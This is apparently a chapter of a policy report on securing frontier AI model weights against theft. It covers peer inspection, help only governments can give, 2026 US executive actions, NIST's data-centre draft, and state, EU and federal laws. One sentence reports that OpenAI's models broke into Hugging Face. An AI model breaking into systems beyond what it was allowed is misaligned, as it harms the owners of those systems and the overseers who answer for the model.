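AI labs would have trouble copying INPO's peer inspections. The power companies of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing one another how they ran their plants. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn methods very valuable to OpenAI. An AI version would therefore need permanent inspectors who don't work for any lab and can't join one soon afterwards.

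Labs also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear each other's failures. A meltdown is public and frightens people away from every nuclear plant, whereas a theft of weights may stay secret, and if it becomes known, customers may just move to a competitor. Labs do sometimes react to each other's failures. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but that failure was public too. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, could also track unplanned shutdowns. Nobody can count undetected thefts, so inspectors would have to judge a lab by its defences and how well they withstand simulated attacks.

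The labs have no mutual insurer that charges more for poor security, and no US agency can close a lab for it. INPO had both an insurer and a regulator with these powers behind it, and it still needed time. Peach Bottom shut down more than seven years after INPO was founded. AI labs may not have that long, because one of them may have a model that dramatically speeds up AI research in 2027.

The accord's signatories could copy the cheapest part now by choosing one independent inspector, having it grade every lab against RAND's SL3 measures, and showing the grades to one another's chief executives and to the hyperscalers that host their models. A hyperscaler with a bad grade of its own would be embarrassed in front of its best customers. But a lab willing to accept the embarrassment could carry on as before, unless a government backed the inspector.

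## What can only governments supply?

Governments can force labs to improve their security, but they can also give labs some help that they can't buy elsewhere. ProtoThema reports that experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* wanted labs to work more closely with Washington, partly because US agencies have specialist skills and secret information about what foreign intelligence services can do.

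### What a company can't buy

A lab notices spies only when they touch its network, its buildings or its staff. An intelligence agency may have an informant inside the foreign intelligence service, so it can sometimes warn a lab while the attackers are still planning. It might also find a stolen model on a foreign server, which the lab could not learn from its own logs. But a warning can expose its source. If a lab fires a spy the day after the National Security Agency (NSA) warns it, the foreign service will wonder how the agency knew. Agencies therefore share their most valuable warnings only with a few people who hold security clearances, if they share them at all.

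Governments can also vet people more thoroughly. A company can check criminal records and call references, but government investigators can also search intelligence files and ask allied services what someone did abroad.

Companies hire friendly hackers, known as red teams, to break into their systems, but these teams are closer to the professionals in OC3 than to an OC5 operation. State hackers have collections of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and years of practice on well-defended targets. The labs' reported SL3 ratings don't seem to rest on red-team tests. Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), so at least Anthropic's rating of "at or just below SL3" is an outsider's estimate.

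A lab would learn much more from a test by state hackers, though the result wouldn't be conclusive. Once the hackers use a secret flaw, the lab will want it fixed, and if the flaw is in popular software, the fix will close one of their own ways into foreign networks. They will be tempted to hold back their best flaws, so a lab that passes could still be breached by a foreign intelligence service that uses its best ones.

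The armed forces need electronics that protect secrets even if an enemy captures them, so they have hardware techniques that would help too. IFP notes that the US government has been reluctant to share some of this anti-tamper technology. The reluctance is reasonable, because a foreign government can buy a commercial chip that uses it and take the chip apart.

Finally, only governments can do real counter-espionage. A company that suspects an employee can search their work computer and fire them, but the FBI can get a warrant, watch who collects the files and make arrests. In the best-known AI case, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a private account in May 2022. Google didn't notice until late 2023, after Ding had taken more than a thousand files. The FBI then searched Ding's home, and in January 2026 a jury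 convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the FBI had come in too late to prevent the theft.

### A national sprint

IFP's 2025 proposal for a national sprint towards SL5 covers nearly all of these gaps. The National Security Council and the White House science office would spend two to three years coordinating more than a dozen agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models.

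| Part | What the government would do | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Help labs and hyperscalers audit their code; develop tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove them correct | NSA and CISA for audits; DARPA for tools |
| Chips | Release techniques against tampering and stray signals; fund research; attack AI hardware in test laboratories | DARPA and the National Science Foundation for research; CISA or CAISI for tests |
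| Suppliers | Track parts from factory to data centre; perhaps approve trusted suppliers and stockpile critical components | Commerce Department for tracking |
| Staff | Design background checks; advise on access controls; set out whom employees should call if someone threatens them | CISA, with CAISI and the Pentagon's vetting agency |
| Buildings | Study what is feasible, build small pilots, then build full-scale sites | Defense or Energy Department, with help from CAISI and others |
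| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter; warn companies about foreign threats; speed up clearances for key staff | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA for attacks; intelligence agencies for warnings |

To make the quarterly attacks as realistic as possible, government hackers would use undisclosed flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and sometimes start with an insider's password. IFP also wants to require companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly. That would need a contract or a law, because an agency that finds a weakness in a private network can't normally order the owner to fix it.

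For the buildings, the order of the steps matters most. The agencies would first study whether they could convert an existing site. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund the small pilot sites, which would only run finished models. Running a model takes far fewer machines than training it, so a pilot could show whether the shielding, the staff rules and the limits on outgoing data work together before anyone builds a site for tens of thousands of chips. It would also give guards and technicians somewhere to practise.

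Full-scale sites would come last. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as universities and contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. IFP's estimate of tens of billions of dollars covers only this step, and IFP gives no price for the others. Most of the others would surely be far cheaper, since software audits and warnings mainly need skilled people. IFP also considers every step worth taking on its own, so a government unwilling to build the data centres could still take most of the steps.

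### What Trump ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed two documents on AI security within a few days of each other. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about the damage AI models can do to other people's computers. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" (different from the "covered models" in the SL5 draft). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

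Testing a model in this way shows how much harm a thief could do with it, but doesn't make the model harder to steal. The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the tasks it assigns is about guarding a lab's weights. The closest is a condition that agencies protect the models that developers share with them, including against insiders. The order also prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could cover some thieves of weights, but intelligence officers in Beijing have little reason to fear prosecution in the US.

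The companion memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is much closer to what IFP wanted. It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats, and joint red-team exercises;
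- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't undertake alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

The list is good, but it commits the government to little. The partnerships "may" include these things, no company has to take part, and everything depends on funding from Congress. An agency could comply by holding a few meetings. By early December the administration didn't seem to have announced which companies had joined or what help they had received. Some of this work would have to be secret, so the lack of news doesn't mean nothing has happened.

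One public example of shared intelligence is the September warning in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies that were copying American models. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies listed signs of distillation that labs could look for, such as subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. They also described "transfer stations", resellers that hide where requests come from, and advised labs to compare notes with cloud platforms and resellers. A public warning like this is useful, but it can include only what the agencies are willing to let China read, and it won't help a lab find a spy on its staff.

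### Who would do the work?

The NSA has the leading role. Trump assigned the partnerships to its AI Security Center, which is part of a unit that already helps defence contractors protect themselves, according to Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The agency is also central to the voluntary testing programme, though the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

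CAISI's voluntary agreements with the frontier developers cover model testing, especially for skills in hacking and biology, and don't oblige anyone to guard weights better. Its future looked uncertain in June. The order gave NIST, its parent agency, only a consulting role, and the memorandum left out the Commerce Department. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted CAISI to keep a central role in testing. They have a point, because a civilian agency can publish its methods and has no spying mission that might make foreign customers nervous. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. If so, CAISI would need many more people before it could replace the NSA.

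CISA is in worse shape. Horizon reported in June that the agency had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. IFP's plan relies on CISA for software audits, staff checks and possibly hardware tests, so CISA must recover or other agencies must take over much of the sprint.

Meanwhile, the administration has created two new bodies. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It started work that month with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November the Justice Department added a task force meant to keep foreign states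 and criminals, among others, from compromising American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). These bodies may improve coordination, but for now a lab that suspects a spy could plausibly call the FBI, the NSA, CISA or either task force, so IFP's request for clear rules about whom to contact looks even more sensible than it did in 2025.

### NIST's draft for data centres

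Guo and Tomlinson's July draft, SP 800-239, is the most detailed official text on the defences themselves. The draft, produced jointly by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI, divides a data centre's computers into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, the storage zone holds data and checkpoints, users and outside data come in through the access zone, and administrators control everything from the management zone.

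The draft then lists threats and possible remedies by type. Firmware is among the greatest worries because malicious code there runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstall. The remedies include checking every user and program continuously, logging all access to models, confidential computing, and having a person approve critical steps such as deploying a new model. The draft also mentions that a high-security site can limit how fast data enters and leaves, as the SL5 drafters want.

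This is sensible but very general. The draft gives no number for the cap and doesn't match its remedies to classes of attacker, so an operator couldn't use it to check whether a site would withstand an OC4 operation. It also covers only the computing environment. It discusses insiders who misuse their access to the computers, but not the background checks that might keep a spy from getting a job at the data centre.

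Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the data centre from customers who might attack it. The draft doesn't turn this into a list of duties for each party. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but assigns more of the actual measures to operators. Relying more on operators is reasonable for firmware, which they control, but would be a mistake for access to the weights, because the lab decides which of its own employees get it.

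NIST's draft SP 800-239 is voluntary, but Wiley Rein points out that NIST's voluntary guidance often ends up in federal contracts. This happened with SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds. SP 800-239 may therefore become compulsory in practice for hyperscalers that sell to the government.

The guidelines will take a while, though. NIST accepted comments on its draft of SP 800-239 until 25 September and doesn't seem to have published a revised version since. The guidelines will come after it finishes that document. For supercomputers, NIST published the comparable groundwork in 2024 and the security controls in 2026. If it finishes SP 800-239 in 2027 and the next step again takes two years, labs will get their guidelines in 2029, which is the end of the SL5 Task Force's target period.

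### Federal laboratories and sites

The government already has places that are good at keeping secrets. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, including some that run supercomputers and others that design nuclear weapons. According to Horizon, the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and the NSA and Cyber Command have begun to study how to put leading commercial models on the government's most secret networks. As a result, the government's copy of a model can be better protected than the lab's original.

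Trump's memorandum also called for a plan, due by early September, to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities. These facilities are for the agencies' own work, so a lab would need a further agreement to move its research into one. Still, the government would have to solve many of the same problems with shielding, staff and chips. If it shared its designs and let labs test their software on site, it would have something close to IFP's pilot without a separate programme.

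### Security in exchange for speed

A government can also compensate a lab for security spending with something other than money. In an earlier example, a $1 billion upgrade saved a lab $360 million and everyone else $3.6 billion. The lab would agree to the upgrade if the government offered it anything worth more than $640 million.

Opening a data centre sooner could be worth that much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new one would earn $3 billion a year. Opening it three months sooner would be worth about $750 million, and would cost taxpayers little if only paperwork was holding it up. Researchers would also get more computing power sooner, which would make up for some of the time they lose to security rules. If the lab rents the data centre, the hyperscaler would get much of the gain, so the two would have to agree on who pays for the upgrade.

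| What the government can offer | What it could ask for | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Shielding and secure entrances in the plans before construction | A 2025 order that speeds up permits for large data centres |
| Federal land, with access to power | A weight enclave on the site, and regular inspections | Four Energy Department sites, chosen in 2025 for AI data centres |
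| Purchase contracts | A minimum security level for the company's best models | NIST's security controls in contracts for cloud services |
| Shared construction | Vetted staff, and room for more than one lab | IFP's proposal |

This kind of bargain works only if companies that refuse the security don't get the speed. President Biden tried something like it in January 2025, with an order to lease federal land to AI developers who would have had to meet security requirements. Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one to speed up permits. Data centres can qualify based on size or cost, and their owners don't have to protect model weights in return. Permits are therefore a weaker incentive than they were, because companies have little reason to accept security requirements for something they already get. Power is more promising because it is still scarce. IFP has separately proposed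 "special compute zones", where developers would get faster permits and power in exchange for accepting stricter security.

Trump does attach conditions when the government is the customer. Under the memorandum, contracts must ensure that, without the government's approval, no company can switch off or alter an AI system the armed forces rely on. Agencies must end their contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions last a year at most. The White House designed these terms to keep models available to soldiers, and they do little against theft. But an agency could use the same kind of clause to require SL3, and later SL4, from any lab that sells to it.

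The government could also place an early order for secure chips. In the example of a $600 million feature for which each buyer would pay $200 million, the chip maker needs three buyers. If an agency with classified models to run were the first buyer, two labs would be enough. I-beams and shielding don't get cheaper this way, because each site needs its own.

### Governments lose secrets too

The obvious objection is that the US government has had serious security failures of its own. In 2015 it admitted that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background records on more than 21 million people. Many of those records came from the same clearance questionnaire that the SL5 draft would adapt for lab employees. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA, and criminals and foreign states soon used some of them. In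 December 2026 officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into systems that the CIA and the FBI use.

In the latest of these cases, Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that the CIA's system was an unclassified one for analysing public information. A break-in there reveals little about the security of the classified networks on which an SL5 site would be modelled. The theft of the hacking tools is harder to discount, since they were among the NSA's most sensitive possessions.

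These failures are a good reason not to give the government copies of weights that it doesn't need, and most of what a lab wants from Washington doesn't require a copy. Agencies can send warnings, check names against their files and run test attacks on a lab's network while the weights stay where they are. Even people testing a model's abilities can usually work through a connection to the lab's servers. The failures are a stronger objection to IFP's full-scale data centres, where several labs might keep their best models behind one set of guards. Each lab would need its own enclave and keys so that a single bribed official couldn't take everything.

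### Slow clearances and large companies

Only the handful of people who receive secret warnings need security clearances. Labs can't wait for a clearance for every new researcher, since the US government took around eight months on average to grant a top-secret one in late 2024, and many researchers aren't US citizens anyway. For everyone else, nuclear power is a better precedent, which IFP also cites. Under federal rules, a power company checks anyone who wants to enter the sensitive parts of a plant unescorted. The FBI supplies the person's criminal history, and the company decides whether to grant access. AI labs could have a similar system, perhaps with a check against intelligence files. Someone would have to decide what happens when the files contain a warning that the lab isn't allowed to see, and applicants should be able to appeal.

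Another worry is that aid will go to the companies that need it least. Google can pay for its own security, and a permit for a $10 billion data centre is useless to a start-up. This is partly unavoidable because large companies own the models most worth stealing. The government can still help smaller labs by publishing designs and software that aren't secret and by renting out secure space in small amounts. A shared site would then help these labs most, because they could never afford to build their own.

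### What the state may want in return

Dependence on the government is a more serious problem, because an agency that vets a lab's staff, warns it of threats and owns its safest building can put a lot of pressure on the lab without any new law.

There are already signs of such pressure. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". The report comes from one journalist who names no sources. Trump's June order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but if the report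 is right, an officially voluntary programme can still be hard to refuse.

The government can also put pressure on labs through its buying power. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court. A lab in such a dispute would be in a much weaker position if the Pentagon also controlled physical access to its data centre.

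However, keeping the state at a distance doesn't necessarily protect a lab's independence. According to VandeHei, one reason for the request to pause was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. They would have had less reason to interfere if they had trusted the labs to keep their discoveries safe. Governments will want to decide what a lab may research more often when its security is worse.

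It would help to separate the agencies that assist labs from those that buy or judge their models, because a lab may not report a suspected spy if it worries that the report will delay its next release. The NSA currently does some of each. For shared data centres, the terms of the lease matter more than who owns the building. A lab would be much safer with a long lease that a court can enforce and a smaller secure site of its own to which it could move its weights.

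## Should the law require high security?

No American law in force specifies how well an AI lab must protect its model weights. California requires labs to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires "adequate" protection but largely lets each lab propose what that means. Congress has told the Pentagon to set firmer requirements, but only for the AI it buys.

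| Law | What it demands | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Disclosure, and keeping one's own promises | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, in more detail | The same developers, if they develop or run models in New York | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
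| EU AI Act and its code of practice (fines since August 2026) | A process for choosing a level and reaching it | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US defence act for 2026 | A level, once the Pentagon has written it | Military contractors, including those that host AI | Lost contracts; triple damages for false claims |

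### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders. The requirement also covers models that a lab uses only in-house, which worry the SL5 drafters most.

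The law sets no minimum level of security. In principle, a lab could promise only strong passwords and comply by using them. A lab that promises SL4 and falls short risks a fine, so company lawyers will want the framework to be vague. A lab can also lower its promises at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fines are small, too. In the earlier example, the $1 billion security upgrade would cost the lab $640 million more than the lab itself would gain, and a $1 million fine hardly changes that.

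SB 53's rule on reporting theft is weaker still. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if someone steals or alters its weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a lab discovered that spies had copied its best model, the law wouldn't require it to tell anyone. Companies listed on the stock market, including Google, must tell investors about serious cyber incidents under separate rules. The gap in SB 53 helps explain why Ro Khanna had to write to AI companies to ask about attempted thefts.

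New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

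The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clauses on weights and theft almost word for word, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The more important difference is the regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. Its rules for them include multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests. It isn't clear whether the department could set a similar minimum for AI labs, because the act mostly requires developers to describe their practices.

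Neither state puts any duty on a company that only hosts other companies' models.

### Europe

The AI Act's binding requirement is one line, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*: developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. A lab can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

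A March 2025 draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would have required at least RAND's SL3. The final version instead has each lab set its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it means to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the lab should expect. The code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a lab with one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect them.

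The code is much more specific about measures. A lab must keep a register of every place where it stores weights, encrypt them, check at least every six months who has access to them, vet the relevant staff, limit how fast data can leave and search training data for signs of tampering. It can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The code requires confidential computing and outside reviews only "as appropriate". When a lab puts a model on the market, it must explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet its security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The code sensibly exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can already download.

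Unlike the American fines, the European ones are large enough to matter. For a lab with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, more than the missing $640 million. But if the lab thinks there is only an even chance of a fine, the expected fine is $450 million and the lab will still not buy the upgrade. The effect of the fines therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office can tell good security from bad. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

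The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally. Every major lab also reports to the AI Office on how it defends its weights, usually without redactions, which makes the office an attractive target too.

A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies and data centre operators to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. The largest face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. But lawmakers didn't have model weights in mind, so the directive has nothing like RAND's security levels.

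### AI that the military buys

The US defence act for 2026 contains several provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* noted. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors, covering insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and to include them in its contracts. The Pentagon can build on the certification scheme it already applies to other contractors. Section 1513 is the only American law intended to require a level of protection, and it applies to hosts as well as developers. But it binds nobody until the requirements appear in contracts, and a lab can avoid it by not selling to the military.

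### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals are open in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As introduced, it would have required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Washington Examiner), but Trahan has since revised it. Each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 comparison in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

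| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What it could do about theft |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Auditors might expose weak security, but couldn't hold a lab to a set level |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Approval could depend on security, but only after a thief has had months to copy the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Evaluators might notice weak security; a thief's deliberate use of a model isn't an unintended action |

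None of the three seems to set a level of protection for weights. Like most of the debate in Washington, they are about what a model might do once its developer releases it. The same is true of Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would get 30 days before each release to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The review would not cover a model that a lab never releases.

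Two looser proposals might do more. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write standards for dangerous AI systems and independent auditors check them, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Those standards could include security. Senate negotiators have also considered a general duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). Courts could decide that this duty includes guarding model weights against spies. But the draft bill would also override state AI laws, so it might remove the disclosure duties in California and New York before any court had decided what the new duty meant.

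Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to override a veto, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

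### Why compel the labs?

Anne Neuberger, the former intelligence official, wants better security to be mandatory. The economic argument for this is strong, because a large enough fine would persuade each lab in the two-lab example to adopt high security whatever the other did. Senator Schiff made a similar argument in October, saying that the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

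Arnold argues that making labs disclose more, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed, can't keep out a foreign intelligence service. That is surely right, since every lab could still be at SL2 even if California had perfect disclosure. Arnold would sort models into three tiers by risk. The least risky would stay almost unregulated. The middle tier would need safety evaluations and enforced secrecy for model weights and the most sensitive methods. For the riskiest, Arnold wants "military-grade governance", with government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearance for staff, and a new kind of classification that treats models and methods as state secrets.

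The tiers and audits are good ideas, but treating models as state secrets is much harder to accept. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens who couldn't get clearances, and a company can't easily sell access to a classified model.

Arnold compares the labs to private nuclear facilities. American regulators require nuclear plants to defend against a specified kind of attacker, with armed guards and regular mock assaults. But since 1967 a federal rule has exempted plant owners from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. Regulators left that to the armed forces. By this precedent, the law could reasonably make labs pay for SL3 and perhaps some of SL4, but SL5 would be largely the government's job.

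### What could go wrong

Rules may become outdated faster than legislators can revise them. California's technology department has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but it can't change the definitions itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting an agency set and revise the standards. Numerical thresholds in law become outdated too. The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

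Another worry is that companies will work to pass inspections instead of keeping spies out. Inspectors like things they can count, such as completed training courses, and collecting evidence for auditors leaves a security team less time to look for intruders. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, thinks writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and would rather have independent verifiers compete and answer for real-world results. This could help, but only if the labs don't choose the verifiers, since a lab that wants to pass will look for a lenient one.

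Security rules also favour large companies because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. An American law doesn't bind Chinese labs, so all the American labs could fall behind them. The earlier break-even calculation suggests that a legislature should be much quicker to require measures that hardly slow research, such as the register of copies in the EU code, than to require an air gap.

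How serious are these problems in practice? Two American industries have lived with compulsory cybersecurity for long enough to give some idea.

### Defence contractors

Since the end of 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security controls from NIST. For years the contractors assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited a sample of them and found that they didn't apply the controls consistently, even basic ones such as multi-factor authentication.

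One company shows how far self-assessment can go wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in 2021. A consultant that it hired the next year arrived at minus 142. The company kept the old score on file for almost another year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. This is a warning about SB 53, under which nobody from outside has to check whether a lab's description of its security is true. (It is an offence under that law to mislead the public about it, but somebody has to find out first.)

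The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Officials announced it in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. The phase-in is scheduled to finish in November 2028, nine years after the announcement and almost eleven years after contractors were supposed to have the controls in place.

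The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment, with its paperwork, would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000. The cost is nearly the same for companies of very different sizes, as critics of regulation would predict. The Pentagon left out the cost of the controls themselves, on the grounds that contractors should already have paid for them. Certification is too new for anyone to know whether it has kept secrets from China.

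AI rules needn't take nine years. CMMC applies to more than 200,000 companies, and the Pentagon had to build up a profession of assessors, whereas a dozen or so labs and their hosts hold nearly all the weights that matter. But even if AI rules took a third as long, that would be three years, and labs would then still need time to build the required security, so it would be better to start the process early.

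### The electricity grid

A blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Although it wasn't caused by a cyberattack, it persuaded Congress in 2005 to make reliability standards for the grid compulsory, including standards for cybersecurity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote the cybersecurity standards, a federal commission approved the first set in January 2008, and most companies had to comply by 2010. A thoroughly revised version took effect in 2016.

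The first version of the rules let each company decide which of its facilities were critical and therefore covered. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, complained that only 31% of companies, and 29% of those that owned or operated power stations, had identified even one. The revised version replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power station. AI policy is repeating the mistake. The draft SL5 standard lets each lab decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, and the EU code lets each lab decide which attackers to expect.

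NERC's rules also had unwanted effects on behaviour. Some power stations can start up without outside electricity, so they are essential for restarting the grid after a total blackout. When NERC revised the rules, its drafters put these stations in the least demanding category, partly because of reports that owners were withdrawing them from restart service to avoid the cost of compliance. A lab might similarly keep a model just below a threshold on paper, or avoid tests that would show the model had crossed it.

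The rules also became outdated, because the drafters had in mind computers that a power company owned and kept in its own buildings. Twenty years after Congress acted, companies still struggled to show that their most important systems could comply if they ran in the cloud. A rule for AI labs has to work for rented computers from the start.

Penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation. In 2019 NERC fined one company, which the press identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations. The total cost to the industry is harder to find, because official estimates mostly measure hours spent on paperwork.

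The evidence that NERC's rules worked is only mildly encouraging. No known cyberattack has ever cut off power to American customers, while Russian hackers cut it off for more than 200,000 in Ukraine in 2015. But Russia was at war with Ukraine and not with the United States, so it had much less reason to attack the American grid. In 2023 a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that Chinese state hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days. NERC's rules mostly don't cover local distribution networks, so this breach doesn't prove that the rules fail where they apply, but it does show that hackers get into networks outside them. An AI law that covered labs but not their hosts would have the same weakness.

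Both cases suggest that legal requirements improve basic security slowly, and that self-assessment makes them less effective. Neither is good evidence that such requirements can keep out a state's best hackers.

### Which kind of rule?

A law could require a fixed level of security, tie the level to what a model can do, test how well the security works, make labs pay for harm, or set conditions for selling to the government. These options differ a lot in how they treat a start-up with one excellent model and a hyperscaler that hosts several labs.

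| Design | A small developer | A hyperscaler hosting several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Pays nearly as much as a giant, unless it rents secure space | Can spread one set of defences over many customers |
| Level triggered by capability | Pays only when its models become dangerous | The most dangerous model it hosts sets the level for every system they share |
| Tests by attack teams | Can use cheap defences if they work | One test of the shared systems can serve every customer |
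| Liability | May go bankrupt before it can pay | Can pay, but will try to shift the blame by contract |
| Purchasing conditions | Can do without government customers | Can hardly refuse, because the government buys so much |

A fixed level of security is the easiest requirement to enforce, but any level will be too high for some models and too low for others, so it makes sense only as a minimum for frontier models. The minimum shouldn't depend on a company's revenue, as the main duties in California's law do. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet would escape those duties, even though its model would be just as valuable to a thief.

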